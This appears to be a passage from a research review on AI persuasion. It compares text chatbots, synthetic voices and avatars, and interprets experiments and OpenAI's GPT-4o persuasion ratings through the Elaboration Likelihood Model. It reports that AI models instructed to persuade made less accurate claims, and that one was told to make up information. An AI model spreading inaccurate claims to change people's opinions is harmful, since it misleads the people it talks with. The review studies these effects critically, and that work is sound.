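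Repetition might make up for some of what listeners lose by not being able to reread. A point that comes up three times in a spoken debate is hard to miss, so speech may interfere less with thinking in a conversation than it did in Chaiken's seven-minute recording about the Christmas bonus. The wider range of ideas is harder to interpret. Students could have been generating more thoughts of their own, which would count as elaboration if those thoughts concerned the merits of the issue. They could equally have been moving between points without examining any closely. Jain and Wang did not measure persuasion. They report an association with the channel, so differences between the students who spoke and those who typed may also have contributed.

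With current systems, researchers can separate the effect of delivery from such differences in content. In the experiments by Frantzi and colleagues and Moore and colleagues, one model wrote the replies and separate software read them aloud, so another group could have received the same replies as text.

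## Does giving an AI a face make it more persuasive?

A speaking AI with a face can be more persuasive than a text chatbot, but nobody has shown that the face is the reason. In the largest experiment, people who talked with an on-screen character chose more environmentally friendly products than people who typed to a chatbot. However, an ordinary-looking character had no significant effect on their environmental attitudes. A much smaller experiment found no significant differences between text, voice and avatar, but it would probably have missed an effect as large as the one in the larger experiment, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

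### Product choices, attitudes and donations

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups of about 95 people. Four groups talked aloud with a character: a beluga whale, an AI-generated likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman with no special expertise. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and a control group had no conversation. Each conversation had to last at least five minutes, and all five AIs were given the same facts about packaging and plastic.

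Before and after, participants did a mock shopping task with four pairs of products: fruit, shampoo, snacks and soap. The products in each pair cost the same, but one had less packaging. The score is the number of low-packaging products a person chose, from 0 to 4. Participants also answered six questions about their environmental attitudes, on a scale from 1 to 7.

The table shows how far each avatar group finished ahead of the chatbot group, after adjusting for starting scores and personal characteristics. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

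| Avatar | Product choice (0–4) | Environmental attitudes (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed woman | 0.398 (0.103 to 0.674) | 0.106 (−0.076 to 0.287) |
| Emma Watson | 0.504 (0.221 to 0.798) | 0.200 (0.020 to 0.374) |
| Beluga whale | 0.506 (0.225 to 0.799) | 0.412 (0.245 to 0.591) |
| Greta Thunberg | 0.604 (0.319 to 0.888) | 0.266 (0.061 to 0.475) |

The unnamed woman gives the fairest comparison with the chatbot because the two had similarly ordinary personas and parallel instructions. Participants made about 10 more low-packaging picks per 100 choices with her than with the chatbot. The other three avatars also improved attitudes compared with the chatbot, but they had their own persuasive strategies, so those comparisons test more than the addition of a face. The whale, for instance, said its water had grown warmer since it was young. Under the ELM, this testimony could count as an argument,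 since it concerns environmental harm, and the whale's cuteness could count as a cue.

The unnamed woman seems to have affected people's product choices but not their attitudes. Judging by the widths of the confidence intervals, her lead was about 0.40 standard deviations for product choice and 0.17 for attitudes, based on the variation left after adjustment. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.28, so the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

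If the gap is real, it is hard to explain with the ELM, in which both routes lead to a change in attitude. But people may have changed their attitudes towards packaging, the subject of the conversation, in a way that barely showed in their answers to questions about the environment in general. Participants may also have worked out which products the experimenters hoped they would choose. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn accept that talking to an avatar could have made this more obvious or given people more practice in applying the advice.

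The effect did not extend to giving money. Participants said what share of a study bonus they would donate to a climate cause, and none of the five AI groups differed significantly from the control group. The estimates ranged from 2.3 percentage points below the control group to 1.4 points above it. Willingness to share climate information did not differ significantly either. Nobody bought or received a product in the shopping task, so it is weak evidence about what participants would do in a shop.

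### What changed along with the face

The unnamed woman's lead over the chatbot could come from her face, her voice or the fact that people spoke their replies instead of typing them. For example, saying aloud that you will buy refills might make you feel more committed to buying them. In *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, Hamada and Gu (2026) describe software that adds or removes only the avatar, but they have not yet tested whether the avatar has any effect.

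The characters were also still images, which makes "avatar" a loose description. In *Future You*, participants in the voice group heard an AI speak while they looked at a still portrait, so that study's voice interface was close to the other study's avatar.

The chatbot and the avatars also used different words. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the chatbot's replies, while the avatars ran on a voice platform from ElevenLabs. An automated classifier found questions or prompts that encouraged reflection in 84% of the chatbot passages it examined, compared with 72% for the unnamed woman. These figures are rough because nobody checked the classifier against human judgements. Questions that make people examine their habits ought to encourage elaboration, but the chatbot group chose no more low-packaging products than the control group (a difference of 0.002).

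The chatbot's complete lack of effect is surprising, because typed conversations with AI have been effective at changing opinions in other experiments. One possible reason is that people usually type more slowly than they talk, so five minutes of typing may cover less. Each AI could compare refill pouches with other packaging once, when it became relevant. If fewer typed conversations reached that comparison, the avatars had an advantage in content as well as delivery.

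The credibility ratings are evidence against an obvious ELM explanation for the avatar's advantage, that a face and voice made the AI seem more credible and this credibility acted as a cue. Participants rated the AI's attractiveness, trustworthiness and expertise on 7-point scales. The unnamed woman and the chatbot both averaged 4.69, and the Greta Thunberg avatar, which had the largest lead in product choice, averaged only 4.74.

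Higher credibility ratings were associated with better results only for the whale, and they statistically accounted for about a quarter of its lead in product choice. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so being persuaded by the whale may have led some to rate it as more credible. Another cue, such as novelty, could still have contributed to the avatars' general advantage, but the experiment did not measure novelty.

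Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn measured need for cognition but used it only as a covariate, to adjust for differences between participants. They could have tested whether the avatars' lead was smaller among people who enjoy thinking, as the ELM predicts if the face or voice was a cue. With only 95 people in the chatbot group, this test could have detected only a fairly large difference. It also could not have shown whether an avatar makes people examine arguments more closely, because the experiment did not vary argument quality.

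### What remained after two months

About two months later, 287 of the 576 participants (49.8%) returned and repeated the shopping task before having another conversation. Only the whale group was still significantly ahead of the control group, by 0.657 choices (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 1.098). The unnamed woman's group was ahead by 0.257, but the interval ran from −0.244 to 0.757, so her effect could have disappeared, stayed the same or grown. No group had significantly better environmental attitudes than the control group.

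The ELM associates lasting attitude change with careful thought, but the whale's result is not good evidence of lasting change. Some participants had another session with their assigned AI during the two months before the follow-up, so the follow-up does not measure how long the effect of one conversation lasts. Among returning members of the whale group, the average score rose from 2.86 just after the first conversation to 3.24 at the follow-up. The control group also improved, from 2.56 to 2.71, perhaps because people learned from repeating the task. Persistence alone would not explain why the whale group's score rose more.

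Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn suggest that the whale may have been a memorable reminder to consider packaging. One participant reported thinking about refills with every purchase since meeting it. However, a participant who talked to the unnamed woman also described changing a habit, and one in the Emma Watson group reported being more aware of refills. The whale's lead over the average of the other three avatars was not quite statistically significant.

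The people who came back were older, more agreeable and more conscientious than those who dropped out, which limits how far the follow-up applies to everyone who started. This probably affects the comparison between groups less, because each group lost a similar share of its members and the analysis gave more weight to the types of people who were less likely to return. The bigger problem is that only 45 to 52 people were left in each group, so the follow-up could reliably detect only differences of about 0.58 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the unnamed woman's original lead in product choice.

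### Why a null result from 23 people per group says little

In *Future You*, Constanze Albrecht and colleagues assigned 92 people to four equal groups. Their system aged each person's photograph by 30 years, and Claude 4 played that person's older self. The text group typed to the older self and saw a still portrait. The voice group also saw a still portrait, but heard the older self speak in a copy of their own voice. The avatar group saw the portrait move as it spoke. A control group talked to an AI with a neutral voice and face. Since the voice group already saw a face, comparing it with the avatar group tested the effect of animating a face, not of adding one.

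The main outcome was how connected people felt to their future selves, rather than whether they agreed with an argument. Compared with the control group, the voice version raised this connection by 0.76 points, the avatar by 0.74 and text by 0.60. All three increases were significant, but the differences between the versions were not. Albrecht and colleagues concluded that how compelling a conversation feels matters far more than its form.

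That conclusion is too strong for the size of the experiment. When two groups each contain n people, the standard error of the difference between them is about √(2/n) standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. With 23 people in each group, this is

2.8 × √(2/23) ≈ 0.83 standard deviations

Albrecht and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, which lowers the threshold somewhat. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.6, the threshold falls to about 0.66 standard deviations, which is still a large effect in persuasion research.

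The *Future You* experiment had only about a 27% chance of detecting a true avatar advantage over text of 0.4 standard deviations after adjustment. An advantage of that size would be about the same as the unnamed woman's lead over the chatbot in product choice. For an advantage of 0.1 standard deviations, close to video's advantage over text in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the chance was about 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a significant result when there is no difference.

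The avatar's clearest lead over text was in how vividly people could imagine their future selves. Compared with the control group, the avatar raised vividness by 1.08 points and text raised it by 0.86. Based on the paper's standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.22-point difference is roughly −0.3 to 0.7, so the avatar could have been slightly worse than text or nearly twice as effective. This null result is too imprecise to contradict the finding on product choice.

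Participants also reported that the avatar had delays and that its lips were out of sync with its speech, so a smoother avatar might have been more persuasive. They rated the avatar as slightly less realistic than the text version (5.41 against 5.71), but the difference was not significant.

### When small talk made an AI less persuasive

A 2009 experiment matched the wording of its text and avatar versions much more closely. In *Persuading Users through Counseling Dialogue with a Conversational Agent*, Schulman and Bickmore had 47 people discuss exercise with a computer character called Elizabeth. She appeared either as text or as an animated figure with synthetic speech, gestures and facial expressions, and the two versions shared 98% of their lines. Participants chose their replies from a short list. Half of them also had an introductory chat with Elizabeth about subjects such as the weather.

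Before and after the conversation about exercise, participants ranked ten statements by how much each would matter in deciding whether to exercise. The table shows the average change in favour of Elizabeth's position, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | No small talk | Small talk |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Animated character | 0.83 | −0.03 |

The text and animated versions had almost the same effect on average, 0.31 and 0.32 points. Because the groups were so small, this is no better evidence that the two are equally persuasive than the *Future You* result. Small talk significantly reduced persuasion (p = 0.03), the opposite of what Schulman and Bickmore had expected. The reduction looks larger for the animated character, but that difference was not statistically significant.

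Schulman and Bickmore explain this with the ELM. Exercise is personally relevant to many people, so participants probably thought about the arguments. Interviews afterwards gave this some support, with one person saying the conversation had made them think more about the subject. But the ELM predicts only that friendliness will matter less to people who are thinking hard. Explaining why it did harm requires something else, such as suspicion of a computer that makes small talk. Need for cognition had no significant effect, though 47 people are too few for a useful test.

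People's opinion of the conversation also poorly predicted how much it influenced them. Those who made small talk with the animated character gave its argument the highest average rating of any group, 6.56 out of 7, but their attitudes did not move towards its position.

### Is social presence a better explanation?

A face might also persuade by creating social presence, the sense that someone else is there. For computer characters, *Wait for It* (Thaler et al., 2026) also counts how sentient the character seems as part of social presence. The simplest version of this explanation is that people apply social rules to computers, so they find it harder to ignore a request from an AI that seems to be there with them.

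This account makes some predictions that the ELM does not. It predicts that an AI will persuade more as it feels more present, even if its arguments are weak and however much the topic matters to the listener. The ELM expects both argument quality and the topic's importance to affect the result. The account also predicts that a long delay before each reply will make an avatar less persuasive because it feels less present, even when people have understood the arguments and trust the speaker.

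The two accounts are compatible if presence acts as a cue or changes how much people think about the message. They conflict only if presence persuades people regardless of how much they think about it.

*The Role of Social Presence in Interactive Agent-Based Persuasion* (Skalski and Tamborini, 2007) tested a combined account with 125 people and a virtual agent that discussed a health issue, varying whether the agent was interactive and whether it was attractive. Skalski (2004) varied the same two features in a dissertation and found that interactivity increased social presence. People who felt more presence relied more on simple rules, but this did not affect their attitudes or intentions.

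People who felt more presence were also more involved in the message, and greater involvement went with more careful thinking and a stronger intention to have a blood pressure check. This second path is close to the ELM's prediction that a channel can motivate people to think. The links from presence onward are only correlations, because the experiment assigned interactivity at random but not presence or involvement. It also compared different versions of an agent, so it does not measure what a face adds to text.

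A virtual-reality experiment shows that a lifelike AI can increase presence, but not that it changes behaviour. In *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality* (Lim, Schmälzle and Bente, 2024), 60 people discussed their health with a GPT-4 coach. Forty met it as a talking character in a virtual living room, and 20 typed to it. On 5-point scales, the virtual-reality groups reported more social presence (3.16 against 2.81) and a much stronger sense of being in the same place as the coach (3.49 against 2.58). The headset and the room may have caused these differences as much as the character's face.

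Afterwards the experimenters offered everyone a snack, apparently as a thank-you, and recorded whether they took a healthy one. This is a better measure of behaviour than a mock shopping task. But Lim and colleagues compared snack choices only within virtual reality, between people whose coach matched their gender and people whose coach did not. The result was inconclusive, and it cannot show whether virtual reality works better than text. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite the study as a case in which embodiment raised presence but did not reliably lead to healthier choices, although the snack comparison does not support that claim about choices.

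A more realistic face may not create more social presence. According to Thaler et al., Nowak and Biocca found in 2003 that people felt more social presence with any image than with none, but more with a less human-like image than with a very human-like one. They attributed this to realistic faces raising expectations that the character's behaviour then fails to meet. This could explain why the avatar in *Future You*, a photorealistic face whose lips moved out of time, had no advantage, and why the whale did well. But *Future You* found no reliable disadvantage either, and the whale said different things from the human characters. Neither study measured social presence, so this explanation is a guess.

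Schulman and Bickmore measured the bond that people felt with Elizabeth, which is related to presence. People who felt a stronger bond liked her arguments more, but their attitudes did not change more (r = −0.14, not significant). This is weak evidence that feeling close to an AI is not enough to persuade people, though a bond is not the same as presence and one short meeting may be too little to form one.

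*How Do Bias Strategies and Appearance Shape Avatar Preferences?*, by Ozono, Schindler and colleagues, came close to testing whether a face changes which kind of appeal works. In the experiment, 102 people watched short videos that recommended eating vegetables before other foods. Each person saw both a human and an avatar present four versions of the case. One version gave only the basic benefits, while the others added data, a professor's endorsement or the claim that most health-conscious young people already did this. In ELM terms, data can serve as an argument, while an endorsement or a claim of popularity is more likely to be a cue.

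Participants generally considered the human more trustworthy than the avatar. However, Ozono and colleagues tested each video separately within four national groups, the smallest of which had 11 people. They did not test whether replacing the human with an avatar changed the advantage of data over an endorsement, which is the comparison relevant to the ELM.

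## Do arguments or cues move people in conversations with AI?

In typed conversations, an AI usually persuades people more when it makes more factual claims. This looks like the central route, in which people weigh the arguments. But people might also take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case without judging any of them. The largest experiments did not vary argument quality, so they leave both explanations open.

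### More claims, more persuasion

The broadest evidence comes from three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They had 76,977 UK adults talk by text with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied the models' instructions. Some models had to tell stories, some had to appeal to the person's moral values, and some had to concentrate on facts and evidence, while others got only a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

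The instruction to concentrate on facts worked best, shifting opinion by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals did worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out people's own experiences.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Instructions that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI had trained for public use. These are associations, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims. An instruction to use facts may also change the tone and structure of a reply.

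Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But false claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. A version of Meta's Llama model was no more persuasive when told to make up information than when told to use facts. This was a weak test, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

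AI models seem to default to this argumentative style even when nobody asks them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models and found logical appeals in 68.9% of the models' replies, compared with 22.6% of human replies to the same questions on Reddit. But a reader may not examine a reply that looks like an argument, so the reply's style does not show whether the reader processed it through the central or peripheral route.

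### Slowing the AI to human speed

In a study first released in June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI's persuasive advantage over expert humans depended on how much it could write. The four experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations, and the human persuaders ranged from online crowd workers to world debating champions. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

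The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies that averaged 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore created a limited AI that matched the debaters' approximate reply length and response time. They also coached the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the unlimited AI |
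|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3 | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 5 | −4.1 points |
| Limited AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 points |
| Unlimited AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | |

The debaters' claim counts are estimates based on the reported increase after coaching, which was 1.6 claims, or 54%.

The limits reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), which left it level with the coached debaters. Conversations with the limited and unlimited AIs had about the same number of turns (6.4 and 6.5), so extra turns do not explain the unlimited AI's larger effect.

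Persuaders that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. With only 13 groups, the difference between those two figures is uncertain. People's ratings also suggest that information mattered. The limits lowered ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much people had learned, by about 12 points out of 100, but lowered ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was by only about 6 points.

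However, the number of claims cannot easily explain why the limited AI only tied with the coached debaters, since it made more than twice as many. Suppose that persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, which is the scale the researchers used, and that the whole 4.2-point difference between the two AIs came from claims. The limited AI's lead over the coached debaters should then have been

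4.2 × ln(12/4.6) ÷ ln(37/12) ≈ 3.6 points

The actual difference was 0.0, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. One possible reason is that part of the 4.2 points came from the wait between messages, which gave people a minute and a half to lose interest or think of objections. The debaters may also have had some other strength that made up for offering fewer facts.

### Are many claims an argument or a cue?

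Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might add something to the case, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person, or people might use the number of claims as a cue. The same ambiguity exists in advertising, where extra arguments may give customers more to consider or lead them to apply a rule of thumb that more arguments are better, as Pozharliev (2025) explains in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm-Generated Content Effectiveness*.

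If every claim added the same amount, tripling the number would triple the effect. The unlimited AI made about three times as many claims as the limited one, but its effect was only about 1.4 times as large (roughly 14 points compared with 10). Diminishing returns like these are what we would expect if people mainly need to hear one argument that suits them. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being that argument. The chance of hearing at least one in n claims is

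1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. But a cue could also have diminishing returns, because few people would notice the difference between 30 claims and 37.

Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment shows how to test whether people are judging the quality of arguments or counting them. According to *“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014), students who would be affected by a proposed exam were persuaded more by three strong arguments than by nine specious ones, while students who would not be affected were persuaded more by the nine. One specious argument claimed that requiring the exam only of graduate students was like racial discrimination. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, cite the experiment to support the idea that people who are not thinking carefully find long messages more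 convincing.

The number of arguments does not always work as a cue. In Chaiken's 1980 experiment, students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after reading two, but the number made no significant difference to students who did not expect to discuss it. This is the opposite of what a simple counting rule predicts and suggests that the extra arguments helped because people considered them. In a 1987 experiment reported in *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, students read three or nine arguments of moderate quality, and the number had no significant overall effect.

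Adding weaker arguments can even make a message less persuasive. Weaver and colleagues showed smokers either the two strongest reasons to quit from a public health campaign or the full list of ten. Those who read two reasons reported a greater inclination to quit (5.36 on a 7-point scale) than those who read all ten (3.90). In a similar test about exercise, the longer list was less persuasive than the shorter one for people with a high need for cognition, but not for people with a low one. This fits the ELM if careful readers judge the average quality of a list while others are impressed by its length. The samples were small, with 34 smokers and 54 people in the exercise test, so the results need repeating.

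If the same thing happens in conversations with AI, padding a case with mediocre claims should make it less persuasive to people who are thinking hard. So far, though, extra claims have been associated with more persuasion. Either the AI's additional claims were nearly as good as its best ones, or many people were not examining them closely. An experiment that varied the number and quality of an AI's claims separately could distinguish between these explanations.

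Someone could consider every claim carefully and still believe a false one, because people can rarely check a statistic in the middle of a conversation. In the expert study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). In the ELM's sense, a false statistic can be a strong argument if nobody recognizes it as false. The weaker link between accurate claims and persuasion therefore doesn't necessarily favour the cue explanation.

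Comparing people by how much they know about the issue doesn't show whether arguments or cues persuade them either. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among those who knew less (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). People who know less are less able to evaluate claims, so they may rely more on the number of claims as a cue. But more of the claims will also be new to them, which gives them more reason to change their minds.

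Some other cues have less support. Emphatic words such as "completely" might make a persuader sound more certain, but the AI used fewer of them than the humans did, and adjusting for such language did not reduce the AI's advantage. Flattery had no detectable relationship with opinion change in the spoken conversations about feminism.

### Do people respond to an AI label?

A label saying that an AI wrote a message is another possible cue, because it tells readers about the source without changing the arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average.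 Although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to persuasion.

The ELM predicts this result if readers were concentrating on the arguments. However, both labels described the author as an expert, so readers who relied entirely on the source might have found the two equally credible and also been unaffected by the choice of label. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*, the messages were also deliberately factual and logical, which may have made readers less sceptical of them than people usually are of AI. The data are from 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

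An average effect near zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. The Debrief, a news site, describes research in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. This resembles a negative b3, which means that a feature makes message quality matter less. But the research concerned the credibility of true and false information, not the persuasiveness of strong and weak arguments, so it does not show that disclosure makes people think less.

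### Does conversation make people think harder?

Talking with an AI might encourage elaboration because people have to respond to its arguments instead of skimming them. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested this idea in two experiments with GPT-4. One concerned immigration (1,862 people) and the other concerned politics in school classrooms (1,819 people). GPT-4 tried to move people away from their existing view in one of four ways:

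- **Generic message.** It wrote a single message with arguments meant for anyone.
- **Tailored message.** It wrote a single message using the person's characteristics and beliefs.
- **Direct conversation.** It argued its case over six turns.
- **Motivational interview.** It spent six turns encouraging people to find their own reasons to change their minds.

Argyle and colleagues found that the two kinds of message and the direct conversation had similar effects, mostly between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. They had expected the generic message to be the least persuasive and the motivational interview the most, but the motivational interview often had the smallest effect, and on immigration it had no significant effect. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points, so conversation probably had no large advantage here.

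Argyle and colleagues suggest that theories of elaboration may need revising, but warn against drawing broad conclusions from one way of encouraging elaboration. The results count against the idea that a short conversation makes an AI's case more persuasive merely by involving people. They are weaker evidence against the ELM, which predicts only that extra thought makes argument quality matter more. People who disagree with a message may also use the extra thought to come up with objections. The experiments kept the AI's main arguments similar across conditions and included no deliberately weak version, so they could not show whether conversation increased the advantage of strong arguments.

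The finding also seems to conflict with the *Science* experiments, in which conversation was considerably more persuasive than a fixed message. The amount of information may explain the difference. Conversations in the *Science* experiments lasted nine minutes on average, which gave the AI time to keep adding claims. Argyle and colleagues' conversations lasted a few minutes at most and covered largely the same arguments as their single messages. Their motivational interview offered no new information and was the least consistent of the four. Conversation may therefore help an AI mainly by letting it present more information.

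### Does the change last, and does it lead to action?

The ELM links careful thought to lasting attitudes and to action, so whether a change in attitude lasts and affects behaviour can also help show whether arguments or cues caused it. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month.

In the expert study's follow-up of 2,782 people five to ten months later, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. This counts somewhat against the idea that the AI succeeded by overwhelming people, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that its influence lasted longer. Based on the 95% confidence intervals, the share remaining could have been about 3% to 26% for the AI and zero to about 26% for the humans. People may also have thought equally little about what the AI and the humans told them.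 The ELM does not specify how much of a well-considered attitude should remain after ten months, so a loss of 85% could fit either route.

The evidence on behaviour is harder to reconcile with the idea that people think carefully about an AI's arguments. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the AI's effects on support for a petition showed little correlation with its effects on signing it, across 15 conditions in one experiment (r = 0.05) and eight strategies in another (r = 0.18). But these correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few conditions. The 95% confidence interval for the first experiment runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible.

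Of the strategies compared, giving people facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but increased signing the least. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. In the first experiment, conditions in which people reported learning more also increased support more (r = 0.87) but did not increase signing more (r = −0.15).

The facts may have changed attitudes by the peripheral route, leaving the new attitudes with little influence on behaviour. But the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who did, which suggests a simpler explanation. Someone who goes from opposing a petition to feeling neutral still has no reason to sign, while a supporter may only need a prompt. To test the ELM's prediction, researchers would have to compare people whose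 attitudes changed by the same amount and see whether those who had thought more carefully were more likely to act.

Facts may affect behaviour more when they concern the action itself. In the expert study's donation experiment, the AI explained what a gift to Save the Children would achieve. Participants who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus than those who had a control conversation, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. The experiment did not compare this approach with other AI strategies, so it cannot show that the facts caused the increase. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

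### How much could an AI say aloud?

If an AI's advantage in text comes from how much it can say, speech could remove part of that advantage. The unlimited AI in the expert study wrote 294 words per reply over about 6.5 turns, or roughly 1,900 words. At an assumed speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a voice would need

(294 × 6.5) ÷ 150 ≈ 13 minutes

The typed conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. If an AI spoke the same words in that time, each reply would take two minutes, and the other person would have about one minute in total to talk.

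Suppose instead that the AI and the person each spoke for seven minutes. The AI would say about 1,050 words, which at its usual rate would contain about 20 claims instead of 37. Using the same logarithmic relationship as before, it would lose

4.2 × ln(37/20) ÷ ln(37/12) ≈ 2.3 points

This is an inference about voice from experiments with text. It assumes that the limited AI was less persuasive only because it made fewer claims, which is doubtful because the limited AI tied with the coached debaters.

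An AI could also make more claims per word. The limited AI made about 12 claims in 350 words, 1.8 times as many per word as the unlimited AI. At that rate, seven minutes of speech would contain about 36 claims, and the AI would keep almost all of its advantage. But listeners might struggle to follow so many claims. The ELM predicts that they would then rely more on cues, possibly including the impression that the AI knows many facts.

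Speech might change the comparison with human persuaders more. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, but could speak more than four times as fast. The AI would lose most of its speed advantage, although it could still recall more facts than most people.

Lower throughput could also be mistaken for a loss of elaboration. Suppose strong arguments shift readers by 10 points and weak ones by 2, and a speaking AI has time to produce only 80% of each shift. The shifts become 8 and 1.6 points, so the advantage of strong arguments falls from 8 points to 6.4 (b3 = −1.6), even though listeners think just as hard as readers. Results for weak arguments can help separate the two explanations, because a voice that hinders thinking should make weak arguments more persuasive, while one that only reduces throughput should make them less persuasive.

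## Through which channels have developers and public bodies tested persuasion?

Most of the large published tests of AI persuasion use text. In 2024 OpenAI, unusually, rated GPT-4o's text and voice separately, but the ratings do not show which persuades people more. OpenAI has since dropped persuasion from the framework that produced those ratings, while Google DeepMind has added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. A benchmark from March 2026 compared text chatbots with campaign advertisements made by people, so it included video only on the human side.

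### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o

The *GPT-4o System Card*, which OpenAI published in August 2024, rated the persuasion risk of the model's voice as low and that of its text as just over the line into medium. Persuasion was one of four kinds of risk that OpenAI then rated as low, medium, high or critical in new models, and it would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. GPT-4o scored low on the other three risks, but a model's overall rating was that of its worst category, so text persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model.

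In the text test, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers, measuring opinions on political topics such as abortion and the minimum wage. The AI was not more persuasive overall, but it beat the human articles in three of 12 comparisons. OpenAI does not specify whether beating them required a statistically significant lead or only a slightly higher average. An AI exactly as persuasive as the writers would have had a higher average in about six of the 12 comparisons by chance, but would rarely have had a significant lead in three.

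OpenAI's voice test involved more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. They listened to a recorded clip or had a spoken conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. OpenAI measured their hypothetical party preferences straight afterwards and again a week later. GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of the human ones.

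The table matches the percentages in OpenAI's chart to those two ratios. The human figures for one week later follow the chart's order.

| Speaker and format | Effect straight afterwards | Effect one week later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, clip | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Human, clip | 7.82% | 1.19% |
| GPT-4o, conversation | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Human, conversation | 8.85% | 1.78% |

Human speakers seem to have been more persuasive in conversations than in clips, but GPT-4o was not. In typed experiments with later models, conversation made an AI considerably more persuasive. GPT-4o may have been poor at spoken debate, but OpenAI gave no margins of error, so the difference could also be noise. Little of the effect remained after a week for either human or AI speakers, so the fading probably had little to do with the voice being synthetic.

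### Why the ratings do not compare text with voice

OpenAI judged each channel against a different human standard, comparing GPT-4o's text with written articles and its voice with people talking. The voice could therefore get a lower rating than the text even if it changed opinions more. For example, if an AI's text and a human article both shifted opinion by 4 points, while the AI's voice shifted it by 6 and a human speaker's by 8, the text would match its human standard but the voice would reach only 75% of its own.

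Comparing the raw effects would not solve the problem, because OpenAI also measured different opinions, about policies in the text test and about parties in the voice test. People may hold one kind of opinion more firmly than the other. OpenAI did not vary argument quality in either test, so the results do not test the ELM's explanation of channel effects. They are more useful for estimating how much would change if a campaign replaced its human callers with an AI.

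The GPT-4o result is now more than two years old. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI has since been more persuasive than expert humans through text, and a current voice model might well beat the human speakers who outperformed GPT-4o.

The persuasion test did at least measure how listeners responded, unlike most of OpenAI's other voice evaluations. The longer version of the *GPT-4o System Card* explains that, for most of those, OpenAI turned existing written test questions into speech, played them to GPT-4o and scored only the words of the reply. This works for checking whether a model refuses a dangerous request, because a refusal depends on what the model says, and GPT-4o refused at about the same rate in text and voice. But persuasion also depends on how the listener reacts to the way the reply is spoken, so the similar refusal rates are no evidence that persuasiveness carries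 over from text to voice.

### OpenAI's shift from testing to monitoring

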